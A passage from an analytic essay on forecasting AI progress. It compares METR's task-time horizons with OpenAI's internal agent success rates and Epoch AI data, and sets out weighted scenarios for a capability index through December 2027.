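Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam adjusted the results upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Google published a similar chart, but it covers only one period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing.

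Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends on using the 80% success rate. In a logistic fit to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. The exact numbers are unreliable, because the fit uses only two groups and three of the four horizons fall outside the range they cover. But the contrast between the two horizons does come from the data, since success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve.

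METR described this effect before OpenAI published its data. In its note on limitations, METR warns that 80% and 50% horizons are not independent, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Getting better at very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Faulty tasks have a similar effect. If a fifth of all requests were impossible whatever their length, no model could have an 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment corrects for some of this, but the 80% figure is sensitive to the size of the adjustment.

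Part of the gap in level also comes from measuring task length differently. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could therefore be much longer on METR's scale. That would explain much of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

OpenAI's measure is also an imperfect record of progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. Success rates understate the improvement if researchers start delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents do badly. OpenAI warns that part of the measured improvement may come from such changes.

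Another measure of real work shows more progress. Epoch AI examined 7,524 contributors' changes to OpenAI's public Codex code between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would take to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This measure relies on AI estimates and covers people working with AI, not AI alone, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that real-world gains are still limited to tasks of a few minutes.

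Critics had questioned the link between the chart and real work long before. Witkin pointed out that no model in METR's first paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and Ernest Davis rejected the vertical axis altogether. They argued that choosing different word-counting and question-answering tasks could put GPT-4's horizon at 30 seconds or 20 minutes, so extrapolating the graph makes no sense.

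I think this objection is weaker than it seems. A 40-fold difference in level is 5.3 doublings, or a little under two years at 131 days per doubling. If the same factor applied to every model, the line would shift up or down but keep its slope. Naam's 33-fold gap would likewise mean a delay of about 22 months if it stayed constant. A changing gap would be a serious problem, because no fixed delay would then convert benchmark progress into real progress. OpenAI's seven months of data are too short to show whether the gap is changing.

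For now it is safer to forecast the horizon and the share of work AI can take over separately. METR's note gives further reasons. Some work isn't worth handing over until an AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, and doubling the horizon doesn't double that share. The same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, so automation of an office job that depends on both could lag far behind the charted trend.

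### Forecasting with more than one model

A forecaster looking more than a few months ahead can write down several scenarios and give each a weight. The next table lists weighted scenarios for the ECI, starting in December 2026. The first row extends the September line. The others start from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on 9 November.

| Description | Weight | Score on 1 June 2027 | Score on 1 December 2027 |
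| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return to the September line | 20% | 175.8 | 182.9 |
| One-time jump, then the old pace | 40% | 181.9 | 189.1 |
| Pace doubles | 25% | 189.9 | 204.1 |
| Pace halves | 15% | 178.0 | 181.5 |

The weights are a judgement, and other people will choose differently. If the trend breaks once or twice every five years, the chance of a break in any one year is between 18% and 33%. The table uses a higher figure, 40%, for a change of pace because the two latest record-setters were far above the line.

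Epoch AI's interval implies an error with a standard deviation of about 3 points for a new model. If each description has that error, the combined 90% interval for a record-setting model on 1 December 2027 runs from 179 to 207, compared with 180 to 186 from the September line alone. Most of the extra width is above the line, which seems right given the recent scores. The combined median is 188, but the forecaster should publish the whole table because the median doesn't show that a quarter of the weight is near 204.

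When a new model arrives, the forecaster multiplies each description's weight by the height of its bell curve at the observed score, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If a record-setting model scores 182 on 1 June 2027, the weight on the old pace after a jump rises from 40% to 81%, and the weight on a doubled pace falls from 25% to 2%. A halved pace still has a weight of 12%, because a score 4 points above its prediction is not very surprising. After six months, the forecaster has learned a lot about whether the pace doubled but not much about whether it slowed.

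Four versions of the same trendline can all be wrong for the same reason, so it helps to include a different kind of model. The AI Futures Project's model is meant to represent how AI speeds up AI research. One METR researcher has published a simplified version, according to METR's February progress report (2026). Such models need assumptions that nobody can check yet, but forecasters can use them to explore what would happen if growth in computing power slowed in 2028, which they can't do with a line fitted to release dates.

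Farmer and Lafond's formula suggests a limit on how far ahead to give numbers. The thirteen reasoning models cover 21 months, so beyond early 2028 the error in the estimated pace is larger than all the other error in the random-walk forecast. Past that point I would give scenarios and the date each one reaches a given level, without a narrow range around any of them.

The forecast should set review dates from the start, perhaps every six months, with an extra review whenever Epoch AI changes its index or METR changes its tasks. At each review, the forecaster updates the weights and keeps the old table so that others can score it. No description's weight should fall below a few per cent, because a pace that seems to have ended may return the following year, and updating by multiplication can't raise a weight from zero.
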